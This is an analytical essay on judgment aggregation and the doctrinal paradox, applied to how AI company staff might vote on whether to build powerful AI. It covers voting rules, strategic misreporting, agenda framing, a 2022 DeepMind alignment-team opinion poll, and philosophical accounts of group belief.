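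Alabert and Farré (2018), in *The doctrinal paradox*, use receiver operating characteristic (ROC) analysis, a method from signal detection, to extend the comparison to larger committees. They plot each voting rule as a point, with the probability of wrongly accepting the conclusion on the horizontal axis and the probability of rightly accepting it on the vertical axis. A perfect rule is at the top left, and random guessing is on the diagonal from bottom left to top right. For the horizontal axis they use the worst case, in which exactly one premise is true. A rule's score is half the difference between the two probabilities, which is the area of the triangle formed by its point and the two ends of the diagonal. In the example above, premise-based voting scores 0.223 and conclusion-based voting scores 0.186.

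Alabert and Farré prove that when the two errors count equally, premise-based voting has the higher score for every odd-sized committee of three or more whose members are right more than half the time but not always. They also introduce an intermediate rule, *path-by-path*, under which the company builds if the people who accept both premises outnumber those who reject S and also outnumber those who reject T. In a group of seven, three might accept both premises, two only S and two only T. A direct vote then fails because three is not a majority, but the path-by-path rule leads to building because only two people reject each premise. In groups of three or five, the rule always gives the same result as a direct vote.

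For a committee of 11, they calculate these probabilities of building when both premises are true and when only one is:

| Chance that a member judges a premise correctly | Premise-based | Path-by-path | Conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56.8% / 18.6% | 25.7% / 4.8% | 16.6% / 2.8% |
| 70% | 85.0% / 7.2% | 60.5% / 2.1% | 47.3% / 1.5% |
| 85% | 99.5% / 0.3% | 97.4% / 0.1% | 94.5% / 0.1% |

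When members are right 70 per cent of the time, switching from a direct vote to a vote on the premises adds about 38 percentage points to the chance of building rightly and about 6 to the chance of building wrongly. The case for a direct vote therefore weakens as a committee grows or its members improve. With 11 members who are right 60 per cent of the time, a direct vote is the best of the three rules only if building wrongly is at least about 4.6 times as bad as wrongly holding back. At 75 per cent, it has to be about 55 times as bad. Better members also help far more than additional ones. A committee that votes on the premises needs 95 members who are right 60 per cent of the time to have a 95 per cent chance of building when both premises are true, but 23 members at 70 per cent and 9 at 80 per cent.

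Alabert and Farré claim that their method completely solves the doctrinal paradox once a group has decided how bad each error is, though they admit that measuring false positives by the worst case is somewhat arbitrary. The method also depends on knowing how often people are right. A court can check how many of a judge's decisions survived appeal, but no AI company has a record of how often its staff have judged correctly whether alignment was tractable.

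List found that the dilemma is almost certain in very large groups of moderately reliable people when both premises are true. He points out that a direct vote in such a group is useless as evidence, because the group will almost always reject the conclusion, even when it is true. A vote on the premises will almost always lead to the correct answer. He compares the direct vote to a medical test that comes back negative for every patient. This again assumes that people judge independently, so a real company should expect a smaller benefit from having more people vote.

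### Being right for the wrong reasons

A company can also make the right decision for the wrong reasons. Suppose S is true and T is false, so the company should not build. With the three members above, premise-based voting leads to that decision with probability 0.831, but the majority judges both premises correctly with probability only 0.784 × 0.784 = 0.615. The remaining 0.216 is the probability that the company decides correctly but misjudges S, either alone (0.169) or along with T (0.047).

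Bovens and Rabinowicz (2004), in *Democracy and Argument*, found that the better procedure depends on whether such lucky decisions count as successes. If the aim is to reach the truth without a mistake along the way, premise-based voting is clearly superior, and in *Democratic Answers to Complex Questions* (2006) they call this superiority universal. The example suggests why. A direct vote produces no official reasons, so one natural test is whether most members were right about both premises. Whatever the truth is, the probability of this is 0.485, compared with 0.615 that each premise is judged correctly by a majority, though not necessarily the same one. The difference can again go only one way, because whenever most members are right about both premises, a majority is also right about each.

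If only the decision matters, Bovens and Rabinowicz found that conclusion-based voting is sometimes more reliable, although premise-based voting usually keeps its advantage. When exactly one premise is true, the three members correctly hold back with probability 0.886 under conclusion-based voting and 0.831 under premise-based voting. Leaving aside the case in which both premises are false, conclusion-based voting is more likely to give the right decision if the chance that both are true is below 30 per cent.

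Christian List objects to this way of scoring. If a disease is rare, a test that always reports "no disease" is right nearly every time, but it is worthless. He prefers to report separately how often a procedure accepts true conclusions and how often it rejects false ones. This is fair if the question is how well a procedure detects the truth. But a company deciding whether to build also has to consider how likely both conditions are to hold, and if it thinks this very unlikely, it has good reason to prefer the procedure that leads it to build less often.

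The reasons matter more if the company will use them again. A company that held back a model because it wrongly thought powerful AI was distant made the right decision this time, but the same belief may lead it to neglect security or cut safety research.

### When the decision is easier to judge than the reasons

All of this assumes that people judge the premises well and have to infer the conclusion. In some cases they judge the conclusion better than the premises. List imagines a space agency's experts deciding whether a shuttle is free from serious risk. It is if and only if every component works. If one component is faulty, each expert may have a better than even chance of noticing that something is wrong, but a less than even chance of identifying the faulty part. A large committee that votes on each component will then pass all of them and declare the shuttle safe. If it votes directly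 on whether the shuttle is safe, it will very probably be right.

This could easily happen in a review of an AI model. Suppose nine reviewers consider whether a model's three safeguards all work. Three think they do. The other six have seen odd behaviour in testing and think one safeguard has failed, but they disagree about which, with two blaming each. Every safeguard passes by seven votes to two, so premise-based voting leads to release even though two-thirds of the reviewers think the model is unsafe. If the reviewers are good at noticing trouble but poor at diagnosing it, the company should listen to their overall verdict.

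A company can therefore ask which questions its people are good at before it decides what they should vote on. For S and T, they are probably better at judging the premises, because they cannot directly observe whether the company should build and have little to go on except their views about timelines and alignment.

### Voting dishonestly

These calculations also assume that people report what they believe. Alabert and Farré do not cover strategic voting, which de Clippel and Eliaz, among others, have analysed, or the behavioural side of the problem, which Bonnefon has studied.

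Under the premise-based procedure, Ben has a reason to lie. He thinks powerful AI is close, but he does not want the company to build it. If he votes honestly, both premises pass and the company builds. If he claims to think powerful AI is far off, S fails by two to one and the company does not build. Cara can get the same result by pretending to doubt that alignment is tractable. Under the conclusion-based procedure, neither gains by lying, because they vote only on whether to build, and an honest vote is the best way to influence that decision.

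Dietrich and List's *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* distinguishes *reason-oriented* people, who mainly want the group to agree with them about the premises, from *outcome-oriented* people, who mainly want it to agree with them about the conclusion. Reason-oriented people vote honestly on the premises. Under the premise-based procedure, an outcome-oriented person who wants to build has an incentive to vote for every premise, and one who opposes building has an incentive to vote against every premise. If everyone votes this way, voting on the premises always leads to the same decision as voting on the conclusion.

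Voting on the reasons may lead to the same decision as a direct vote but leave a false record of what staff believe. Take the earlier company of 100, in which 65 people accept each premise but 65 oppose building. If all of them care only about the outcome, the 65 opponents of building vote against both premises, and each fails by 65 to 35. The company does not build, just as it would not after a direct vote. But its official position is now that powerful AI is not close and that alignment is not tractable, although most of its staff believe the opposite on both points. Management would have learned nothing about staff's views on timelines or alignment from a direct vote, which is better than being misled about them.

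No voting rule fully solves this problem. List reports a theorem he proved with Dietrich for agendas like this one. If a rule works for every combination of views, counts everyone equally, respects unanimous opinions and always gives a complete and consistent result, then someone will sometimes gain by misreporting. Endriss and colleagues show that on large and complicated agendas, working out how to manipulate a premise-based vote can be very hard even for a computer (it is NP-complete). They warn against relying on this difficulty as protection, and it would not protect against Ben, who could work out how to misreport without a computer.

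Open discussion might help more. List mentions two possible reasons, though he treats both as unproven. Colleagues may expose a person who misreports their views, and people who deliberate together may come to care more about the group's reasons. If Ben has spent a year telling colleagues that powerful AI is close, he will find it awkward to vote the other way in front of them. But an open vote also lets managers see who opposes the company's plans, which could lead staff to hide their disagreement.

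### Choosing the questions

Whoever writes the ballot can sometimes change the result without changing anyone's opinion. Dietrich (2006), in *Judgment aggregation: (im)possibility theorems*, imagines a cabinet split into three equal camps over whether it can afford a budget deficit and whether to spend more on education. The first camp says yes to both. The second thinks the cabinet can afford a deficit but denies that this would justify more spending. The third thinks being able to afford a deficit would justify more spending, but that the cabinet can't afford one. If the cabinet votes on the deficit and the spending, a majority rejects the spending. A minister who wants the money can instead put the deficit and "if we can afford a deficit, we should spend more on education" on the ballot. Both pass, and together they commit the cabinet to spending more.

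At an AI company that votes on premises, people who want to build gain by dividing a condition into parts. Suppose T combines two claims, that current safety methods will work on more capable systems and that the company will have time to apply them. If 60 per cent of staff accept each claim but only 45 per cent accept both, T fails when staff vote on it as a whole but passes when they vote on each claim separately. By the one-direction argument, dividing a condition can turn a rejection into an acceptance but never the reverse. Adding a new condition has the opposite effect, since it gives the company one more chance to refuse. An outsider who sees a long list of approved conditions therefore cannot tell whether the company was thorough or split one doubtful condition into several easier ones.

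Two lists of statements that settle the same questions can give different answers. If Ann, Ben and Cara vote on S and T, the company builds. If they vote on S and on "S and T are either both true or both false", S passes by two to one and the second statement fails, because only Ann accepts it. The company must then conclude that T is false, so it does not build. The second statement would look odd on a staff ballot, but Dietrich proves that the problem is general. On any agenda with at least two genuinely different propositions, a rule whose results are always complete and consistent, and vary with what people think, can be immune to this kind of rewriting only if it makes one person a dictator.

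Dietrich recommends fixing a set of logically independent premises and deciding each one by vote, which is a generalized form of the premise-based procedure. Somebody still has to choose the premises, so a company has good reason to publish its list before anyone knows how staff will vote.

### Whether a company should agree on its reasons

The strongest arguments for conclusion-based voting concern agreement, not accuracy. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes *incompletely theorized agreements*, in which people agree on a decision without agreeing on why it is right. He had judges in mind, and he favours public deliberation in politics, but List extends the idea to group decisions generally. On this view, a group that agrees on what to do often doesn't need to agree on its reasons. It may be unable to, and trying may offend people who would otherwise have been content. For example,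 citizens can agree that everyone has human rights while disagreeing about whether those rights come from God. A state that took an official position on this would alienate some of them for no obvious benefit.

Similarly, the three reviewers who each failed a model on a different test all want to withhold it, and a direct vote lets them do so. If the company required a majority to agree on a reason first, no reason would pass, and the company might release the model or lose a month arguing.

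Pettit favours voting on premises because he thinks a group that acts on reasons should be able to state and defend them. List divides this into two demands. Decisions should have publicly agreed reasons behind them, and the reasons and decisions should be coherent as a whole. People expect both of an individual, and on this view they should expect the same of a group with power over others. If a company announces only that it will not build, outsiders can't check its reasoning or predict what it will do next year. If new evidence then showed that powerful AI was much closer than anyone thought, they would have to guess whether the company's reasons now required it to build, whereas a premise-based vote would have let them check this against its stated reasons.

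A defender of Sunstein's approach could reply that the company can vote again. If the new evidence convinces Cara of S, she will change her vote, and the company will build without adopting a theory of timelines. I find this convincing for decisions that concern only the staff, but a regulator or a worried public needs to know in advance what would change the company's decision, and they can't learn that from a promise to vote again.

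The demand for reasons is hard to meet when the reasons are too contested to settle. List thinks a group should normally take a position on factual questions it can resolve without great trouble, but may do better to leave out even a factual question that deeply divides people, such as whether God exists. T is probably easier to settle than that, since experiments bear on it, but at many companies a vote on T would currently record disagreement more than resolve it.

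List concludes that neither procedure is right for every decision, and illustrates this with two courts whose judges are divided in the same way. In the first, three judges each think the defendant committed a different crime. All three would send him to prison, but a majority rejects each charge. In the second, three judges each think a different procedural error spoiled a trial. All three want a retrial, but a majority denies each error. List would have the first court vote on the charges, which frees the defendant, and the second vote on the retrial, which gives him another hearing. In both cases he chooses the procedure that protects the defendant from the worse mistake. By the same reasoning, the company whose reviewers each distrust a different safeguard should vote on whether to withhold the model, if a wrongful release would be worse than a wrongful delay.

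A group has to choose its procedure before it votes. If Ann, Ben and Cara already know one another's opinions and care about the outcome, Ann will argue for voting on the premises, and Ben and Cara will outvote her in favour of voting on the decision. A first vote on how to vote, which Kornhauser and Sager propose for judges, would then only repeat the original disagreement. Alabert and Farré's solution likewise requires a group to decide how bad each error would be before anyone votes.

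## Official positions that no member of staff holds

Voting on the premises gives a company a consistent official position, but it may be one that nobody there believes. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara add a third claim, F, to their agenda, which is that "our being at the frontier makes the outcome safer". The frontier is the small group of developers with the most capable models, and F appeals to people who think their company is more careful than whoever would otherwise take its place. Ben and Cara accept F, and Ann rejects it.

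| | S: within five years whatever we do | T: alignment is tractable enough | F: our being at the frontier makes the outcome safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cara | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes (2 to 1) | Yes (2 to 1) | Yes (2 to 1) |

Each premise passes, but each person rejects one of them. How much this matters depends on how the three people think the premises affect whether to build.

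### Majority support for every part

Suppose all three think that any two of the premises are reason enough to build. Each of them accepts two, so they all want to build. The company publishes a strategy paper that affirms S, T and F and concludes that the company should build. The paper is consistent, a majority accepts each premise, and everyone accepts the conclusion, but nobody accepts all three premises.

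This is not a discursive dilemma, so a reader who checks the paper for contradictions will find none. But if everyone learns that S is false, the paper and the staff will no longer agree. The paper still supports building, because two premises are enough and it still has T and F. Ann is left with only T and Ben with only F, so both turn against building, and the staff now oppose it by two to one. An outsider relying on the paper would wrongly predict that the staff would still support building.

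When a majority of staff accepts each claim in a paper, at least one person must accept both claims if there are only two, but with three, as List and Pettit point out, there may be no one who accepts them all.

*Logics for Modelling Collective Attitudes* (Porello, 2017) uses a non-classical logic with two kinds of "and". One requires a single group of people to support both parts of a statement, while the other allows a different group to support each part. Classical logic treats the two as equivalent. Most readers of strategy papers probably do too, and take "S and T and F" to mean that the same staff members believe all three.

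### A decision that everyone opposes

Now suppose that building requires all three premises to be true. Ann, Ben and Cara then all oppose building, but the company still builds under the premise-based procedure, just as the earlier company released a model that all three of its reviewers wanted to withhold.

This company could publish the same strategy paper as the company whose staff all wanted to build, and a poll on S, T and F would give the same totals at both. The companies differ only in the connecting rule, which strategy papers often leave vague.

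Porello observes that when three judges face the usual two-premise dilemma, only one of them draws the inference from the premises to the verdict, and otherwise only the court as a whole draws it. With three premises, no individual judge does. Whoever chairs the meeting applies the rule and announces a decision that nobody else reached and that the chair may not have reached either.

The company can easily detect this by asking staff about the decision as well as the premises. It then knows that it has to choose which answer to follow.

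### Wording that each person reads differently

A committee can also agree on a sentence while disagreeing about what it means. Suppose the three sign a statement that "the company should stay at the frontier of AI". Ann takes this to mean training the most capable models in the world. Ben takes it to mean matching competitors but never overtaking them. Cara takes it to mean leading in safety research, even if the company's models are much smaller.

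Ann, Ben and Cara would all vote for the sentence in a poll, but if the company put the three policies on the ballot separately, each would get one vote. Sunstein defends incompletely theorized agreements, in which people settle what to do and leave the reasons open, but these three have not settled what to do. Their disagreement will become apparent when somebody has to approve the next training run.

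The theory of judgment aggregation assumes that a proposition means the same thing to everyone who votes on it, so it is little help when voters interpret the proposition differently. Voters' comments can reveal these differences, which no calculation on the vote totals can detect.

### What published totals can reveal

Outsiders usually see only the *marginal totals*, the number of people who accept each proposition. These set limits on how many people accept all of them. Suppose that *a* of *n* people accept each of *k* propositions. Then *n* − *a* people reject any given proposition, which makes *k*(*n* − *a*) rejections altogether. Everyone who fails to accept the whole list accounts for at least one of those rejections, so at most *k*(*n* − *a*) people fail to accept it. The number who accept everything is therefore at least

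max(0, *n* − *k*(*n* − *a*)),

and it is at most *a*.

If six of eight people accept each of four propositions, the number who accept all four is at least 8 − 4 × 2 = 0 and at most six. It is zero if two people reject the first proposition, another two reject the second, and so on, so that everybody rejects exactly one. It is six if the same two people reject all four, and the published totals are the same in both cases.

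| Accept each proposition | Accept both of 2 | Accept all of 3 | Accept all of 4 | Accept all of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 8 people | 6 to 7 | 5 to 7 | 4 to 7 | 0 to 7 |
| 6 of 8 people | 4 to 6 | 2 to 6 | 0 to 6 | 0 to 6 |
| 5 of 8 people | 2 to 5 | 0 to 5 | 0 to 5 | 0 to 5 |

When support varies between propositions, the minimum is *n* less the total number of rejections, or zero if that is negative.

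The level of support for each claim is therefore a good guide to whether staff accept a short list of claims as a whole, but a very poor one when the list is long. If 90 per cent of staff accept each of ten claims in a strategy paper, it is still possible that nobody accepts all ten. An outsider would need to see more than 95 per cent support for every claim to be sure that most staff accept the whole paper. These are worst cases, and real opinions are seldom distributed this way, but the totals cannot show whether they are.

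Publishing how many staff accept each pair of premises helps, though it may not show whether anyone holds the whole official position. Suppose two companies have seven staff each. At the first, one person accepts S, T and F, three people each accept a different pair, and three each accept a different single premise. At the second, two people accept only S and T, two only S and F, two only T and F, and one accepts none. At both companies, four people accept each premise and two accept each pair, but only the first has an employee who believes the whole official position.

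Readers can tell whether any member of staff holds the whole official position only if they know how many people hold each complete combination of views, and in a small team those numbers might reveal who said what. A company that wants to protect its staff could ask them whether they accept the entire list of official positions, and also publish how many do.

### DeepMind's alignment team in 2022

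*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* records how far eight members of the alignment team at DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, agreed with 43 arguments from a list by Eliezer Yudkowsky that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is likely to end in catastrophe. An index of the team's posts, *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (Vika, 2022), dates it to 12 August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out.

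Each person rated the arguments on a scale from "agree" through "unclear" to "disagree" and could add anonymous comments. All had read the original list at some point, but some answered from the full text and others from summaries of a sentence or two. They gave their own opinions and did not claim to represent DeepMind or its other safety researchers.

The post lists nine arguments they agreed on most. These include the claims that AI will not stop at human ability, that a sufficiently capable system with the wrong aims could easily take over, and that training a system on an objective does not by itself make it pursue that objective. They also largely agreed that *corrigibility*, a system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, does not come naturally to a system that reasons about how to bring about outcomes.

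They disagreed most with four arguments. One was that safety requires a "pivotal act", which means using an aligned AI to carry out a large task that stops anyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world. Another was that a world on course to survive would already have a plan.

The team split on sixteen more, several of them close to S and T. Members disagreed about whether the world could cooperate to avoid building AGI, whether narrower systems would be enough to get through the dangerous period, whether rapid gains in capability would break many safeguards at once, and whether people could check any AI output powerful enough to make a difference.

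The nine points of agreement guarantee little about how many of the team hold all of them. Even if seven of the eight members had agreed with each point, the lower bound on the number who agreed with all nine would be zero. At least one person is certain to hold all nine only if the nine rows contain at most seven answers short of agreement in total.

The full table would not show whether anybody holds the combined view either, because the team sorted each row from "agree" to "disagree", so a column doesn't correspond to a person. If someone sorted the answers of Ann, Ben and Cara this way, the rows for S, T and F would all read "yes, yes, no". Read as people, the columns would show two colleagues who accept every premise and one who accepts none, when each person actually rejects exactly one. Sorting protects the respondents' anonymity, but it removes the information about which answers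 came from the same person.

The comments contain links between answers that are missing from the ratings. One person agreed that an AI's capabilities will spread beyond the tasks its builders intend, but only if narrow systems are insufficient. The claim about capabilities is one of the nine points of agreement, while the condition is one of the sixteen splits. Someone who gave that answer but doubted the condition would count as supporting a claim they did not expect to matter.

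Respondents also often accepted an argument but rejected the conclusion Yudkowsky drew from it. For example, one mostly agreed that some problems will first appear only in dangerous situations, but called this misleading because researchers can create similar problems earlier and study them safely. In the theory's terms, that person accepted the premise and rejected the connecting rule. A reader who counted the agreements and then applied Yudkowsky's rule could attribute to the team a pessimism that few or none of its members shared. The post acknowledges that many of these answers were recorded as "mostly agree", "unclear" or "mostly disagree", and that two scores would have been better, one for the statement and one for its implications for risk.

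People read the phrase "pivotal act" in different ways. One person agreed that no weak system could perform such an act, provided that the term meant a discrete, powerful move that changes the whole strategic situation. Another agreed if it meant preventing any other AGI from ever existing. On whether a pivotal act is necessary, one person mostly agreed but thought a strategy on a human timescale would probably be enough, while another disagreed if the term meant a sudden move rather than anything that ends the period of acute risk. These two may well hold the same opinion, yet their ratings fall on opposite sides of the scale. According to the post's summary, "we" think it necessary to end the period of acute risk but reject the pivotal-act framing. This may fairly describe what the eight had in common, but it comes from the comments, and nobody could have worked it out from the ratings.

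In a later review of the post, its author guessed that the answers probably still held for the team, perhaps with a little more disagreement, but she had not repeated the poll. She had hoped other groups would run their own, and as far as she knew none had. The poll recorded the opinions of eight people in 2022, so it is weak evidence of what the team thinks today.

### Papers whose authors do not believe every claim

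Scientists have the same difficulty when they write together. Bright, Dang and Heesen (2017), in *A Role for Judgment Aggregation in Coauthoring Scientific Papers*, argue that a co-authored paper need not state what its authors believe as a group. Each claim needs the support of a majority, but no author has to agree with all of them. According to a note on the first page, each proposition in their own article has the support of at least two of the three authors. The article ends by highlighting three propositions as its main conclusions. Each author could reject a different one, so it is possible that none of them believes all three.

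Bright and colleagues derive this rule from norms that the sociologist Robert Merton attributed to science in 1942. Scientists should judge a claim without regard to who makes it, so each author's opinion counts equally. They should also expose every claim to the same scrutiny, so each claim needs the same level of support. A paper must not contradict itself or leave out what follows from its claims. Bright and colleagues escape List and Pettit's theorem by giving up universal domain, which means accepting that a group should not publish a paper if its majority views are inconsistent.

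This rule would permit a strategy paper that recommends building if all the company's staff want to build, but not if they all oppose it, because then none of them would support the conclusion.

The obvious alternative is to require all authors to accept everything in a paper. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors comes close by asking authors to have full confidence in the accuracy and integrity of their colleagues' work. Bright and colleagues think this is too strict for large projects and that working scientists ignore it. Some physicists do refuse to sign. In 2008, nearly a third of the roughly 600 members of a team at the Fermilab particle accelerator kept their names off a paper the team posted, which presented evidence that some took as a sign of new particles. But the biologist Richard Lewontin put his name to a celebrated 1979 paper with Stephen Jay Gould, and said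 much later that he did not entirely agree with its more polemical sections, which Gould had written alone. Bright and colleagues' rule requires a majority, which for two authors means both, so under it Gould should have published without Lewontin.

A company differs from a team of scientists in ways that weaken the case for majority support. Scientists who cannot agree can decline to publish, but a company that cannot agree on its reasons must still decide whether to build. Its staff can also seldom remove their names from a statement, since it usually carries only the company's name. Bright and colleagues admit that publishing claims one doesn't believe may violate an intuitive norm of honesty, and they leave open whether such a norm applies to science. They suggest listing the central claims of a draft, asking each contributor to vote on them, and editing the draft to fit, which a company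 could also do. This would catch claims that most of the staff reject, but it would not show whether anyone accepts all the claims.

### Pettit's argument that a group has attitudes of its own

A company can have an official position that nobody who works there believes. Pettit argues in *Groups with Minds of their Own* that such a position belongs to the group itself.

1. A group with a shared purpose has to make judgments about how to pursue it. It usually has to discuss them, so over time it builds up a record.
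2. Sooner or later that record will settle how the group should answer a new question, and the members' votes may go the other way.
3. A group whose judgments conflict cannot pursue its purpose effectively, or convince its members and outsiders that it is doing so.
4. The group must therefore enforce consistency on its judgments as a group, even where this means overriding what most or all of its members think.
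5. Anything that forms judgments and intentions, keeps them consistent and acts on them has attitudes of its own. A group that enforces consistency does this, and its attitudes can differ from those of every member.

Pettit illustrates the last step by adding a third premise to his workers' vote on electrical safety, that the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different premise and so opposes giving up the pay rise, but a majority accepts each premise. The chair can then announce, "Colleagues, our intention is fixed: we will forego the pay-rise." At that moment no worker intends to give it up, and they will come to intend it only because the group has decided.

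The argument's first step fits AI companies well, since they publish a great deal about their purposes and policies. The claim that a group must avoid inconsistency is less convincing. Pettit allows that a group may occasionally live with a contradiction, openly or covertly, and denies only that it could do so habitually. But a company with a popular product can probably survive many contradictions between its policy papers, because few of its customers read them. The pressure to be consistent comes from people who do read them, such as regulators, journalists and the company's own staff.

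The theorem also doesn't show that a consistent company must take positions that nobody on its staff holds. To be consistent, the company must overrule a majority on something, but it could do this by adopting one person's complete set of judgments. If it adopted Ann's, it would accept S and T, reject F, and not build. This would overrule Ben and Cara about F, but at least one person would believe the official position, and everyone would agree with the decision. Pettit expects groups to do otherwise because nobody takes a group seriously if it routinely drops its earlier commitments to suit its latest vote. The case for attitudes that no member shares therefore depends mostly on the group's earlier commitments, and is weaker when a company settles all the questions at once.

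The final step relies on the view that having a belief means behaving in the right organized way, which many philosophers share but some reject. Pettit considers the objection that a mind requires some special material, and replies that brain tissue isn't inherently mental either. He calls groups persons only "of a bloodless, bounded and crudely robotic variety", with no perception or memory of their own and no degrees of belief. On his account, a company could therefore accept S but could not be 60 per cent sure of it.

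Nor does he think that a group's attitudes exist apart from its members. If two groups have members with the same judgments, related in the same way and disposed to accept the same procedure, the groups have the same attitudes. The procedure matters because two companies whose staff hold identical opinions can have opposite official positions if one votes on premises and the other on conclusions. An official position therefore seems unlikely to be a good guide to what the staff know.

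*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* compares the weight, as precedent, of reasons that a majority of a court's judges supported with that of premises that the court stated but only a minority supported. Equal weight would suggest that the court had a mind of its own. If the reasons with majority support carried more weight, the court's view would look like a summary of its members' views. The results showed no gap between the group's attitudes and its members'. This counts against Pettit's claim that groups can have minds of their own, at least for courts, though later judges, unlike readers of a company's website, have professional reasons to count votes.

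### Accepting a statement without believing it

Some philosophers reply that groups accept claims rather than believe them. Bright and colleagues quote L. Jonathan Cohen, for whom accepting a claim means adopting a policy of treating it as a premise in some context, whether or not one feels it is true. A lawyer can accept her client's innocence in this sense for the length of a trial. K. Brad Wray argues that so-called group beliefs are acceptances in Cohen's sense. People can't believe things at will, and their beliefs are fairly stable, whereas groups adopt views to serve practical goals and often change them for irrelevant reasons.

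Companies often act on assumptions without believing them. A company might plan its hiring and security on the assumption that powerful AI is five years away, because preparing too late would be worse than preparing too early. This can be reasonable even if nobody on staff believes the assumption. But the company should then say that it is a planning assumption. If the company announces it as a belief, the public will take it as a forecast that the company has not made.

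The reply works less well against a decision that a company derives from its premises. Ann, Ben and Cara voted sincerely on three factual claims, and the company derived "we should build" from the results. They did not choose to accept that conclusion because it was useful. Pettit could also grant that the company only accepts its position and still maintain that what it accepts is different from what any member accepts.

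The distinction matters more for a rival account associated with Margaret Gilbert, on which a group believes something if its members have openly expressed willingness to accept it together as the group's view. On this account, even a compromise that nobody finds convincing becomes the group's belief. *Believing is said of groups in many ways* (2021) describes a group that has minutes to predict the winner of a horse race. Most members favour Cisco and put Whiskey last, while the rest favour Whiskey and put Cisco last. They all agree to name Jasper, everybody's second choice. With more time, the majority would have persuaded the others to pick Cisco.

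The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects that a belief should not depend in this way on how much time the group had. The post replies that individuals' beliefs also depend on time, since people often judge differently when rushed. That seems right, but it does little to help someone who relies on the group's answer. If half of a company's reviewers think the risk is high and half think it is low, and so they settle on "moderate risk" the night before a launch, the public gets an assessment that none of them holds.

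### Lackey's objection from the members' evidence

Lackey objects more broadly that accounts like Pettit's and Gilbert's allow a group's beliefs to be independent of what its members believe and why. Dunn describes Lackey's alternative in a review of her 2021 book, *The Epistemology of Groups*. On her account, a group believes something only if a significant percentage of its operative members believe it and their grounds, added together, are not substantively incoherent. The operative members are those whose views count for the group's decisions, which at a company might mean only its board. By this test, a company cannot believe that it should build if everyone there thinks that it shouldn't.

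The requirement about grounds addresses groups that agree on a conclusion for conflicting reasons. Suppose half of a company's staff want to build because alignment is so hard that researchers need powerful models to study it, and the other half because alignment is so easy that building carries little risk. New evidence that alignment is hard would strengthen one half's case and weaken the other's. Lackey would say the company has no belief about whether to build, because nobody can say whether the evidence supports building and the two halves would want to do different things next.

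Dunn replies that Lackey's account has the same trouble. He imagines security advisers who all think a foreign country is stable, some mainly because its economy is sound and others mainly because its politics are. Their grounds fit together, so Lackey must say that the group believes the country is stable. But if the economy collapses, it is no clearer what should happen to the group's belief. Ann, Ben and Cara are in the same position when all three want to build. Their combined grounds, S, T and F, are coherent, but losing S would turn two of them against building and would not change Cara's mind. Dunn suggests that if this disqualifies a group from having a belief, there may be few group beliefs.

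*Believing is said of groups in many ways* concludes that no single account of group belief is adequate, because people attribute beliefs to groups for different purposes. If a company hires engineers and buys chips, saying that it "believes that it should build" explains its behaviour well enough, however confused its staff's reasons are. But attributing a belief to the company in this way would be a poor basis for deciding whether it has lied.

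Lackey's best-known objection is about lying. She imagines a tobacco company whose three board members know that smoking is safe if and only if it causes none of lung cancer, emphysema and heart disease. Each thinks that it causes a different one of these and not the other two. All three therefore believe that smoking is dangerous, but if they vote on each disease separately, they decide two to one that smoking doesn't cause it. On Pettit's account, the company then believes that smoking is safe. Lackey says that the company is lying when it tells the public this, and that an account on which it speaks sincerely must be wrong.

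Dunn thinks this objection works against Gilbert, because a board could escape any charge of lying by agreeing to accept whatever suits it. He doubts that it works against Pettit, because nobody can steer the result if the company's charter fixes the voting rule and members report their real opinions.

The 2021 post also questions whether the company is lying, and replaces it with a public health committee so that the case has no villain. The committee considers the same three questions, and its members believe that a risk is absent only if they are more than 95 per cent sure. Each member is 99 per cent sure about two of the diseases and 93 per cent sure about the third, which differs from member to member. None of them believes that smoking is safe, because each can be at most 93 per cent sure that all three risks are absent. But their average confidence is 97 per cent for each disease,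 so the committee could be more than 95 per cent sure that all three are absent. If it then announced that smoking is safe, it would be odd to call the announcement a lie.

The same numbers still count against Pettit's account. If the three risks are independent, the committee's confidence that smoking is safe is 0.97³, or about 91 per cent, which is below its own standard. The committee approves smoking either way, because its vote records what each member believes but not how confidently.

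Dunn reports that Lackey also distinguishes assertion from belief. People can authorize someone else to speak for them but not to believe for them, so a group can assert things that no member has asserted. This distinction suits official positions better than the argument over belief does. On this view, a company that derives "our model is safe" from separate votes has made an assertion, and outsiders can hold the company to it whether or not the company has a mind. But the assertion lacks the authority of the reviewers' expert opinion. If the company knows that every reviewer thinks the model unsafe, each because of a different test, and publishes only the derived verdict, it has misled its readers even if it followed its procedure honestly.

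## Combining probabilities and dates instead of yes-or-no views

A vote counts someone who is 51 per cent sure of a claim the same as someone who is 99 per cent sure. If staff instead reported credences and the company averaged them, nobody would have to turn a doubtful opinion into a yes or a no. This would partly solve the dilemma, because a company can always pool credences into a consistent set. But it would still have to choose between pooling the reasons and pooling the decision, and that choice can determine whether it builds.

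Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara report the credences below. Each treats S and T as independent, meaning that learning whether one was true would not change their credence in the other. They therefore multiply their two credences to get their credence that both are true.

| | S | T | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Ben | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Cara | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Average | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.33 |

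If the company averages the credences in each premise separately and multiplies the results, its credence that both are true is about 0.40. If it averages the three credences in the last column, it gets 0.33. A company that builds only when this credence exceeds 0.35 would build under the first method but not the second.

A threshold of 0.35 suits a company that thinks the harm from building wrongly would be a little over half the good from building rightly. A much more cautious company would hold back under either method. The two methods conflict here only for thresholds between 0.33 and 0.40.

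The size of that range depends on how views on S and T go together across the staff. If *s* and *t* are a person's credences in S and T, then

average of *st* = (average of *s*) × (average of *t*) + covariance of *s* and *t*.

The covariance is positive if people who are confident of S tend to be confident of T, and negative if they tend to doubt T. Here it is 0.33 minus 0.40, or −0.07. It always lies between −0.25 and 0.25.

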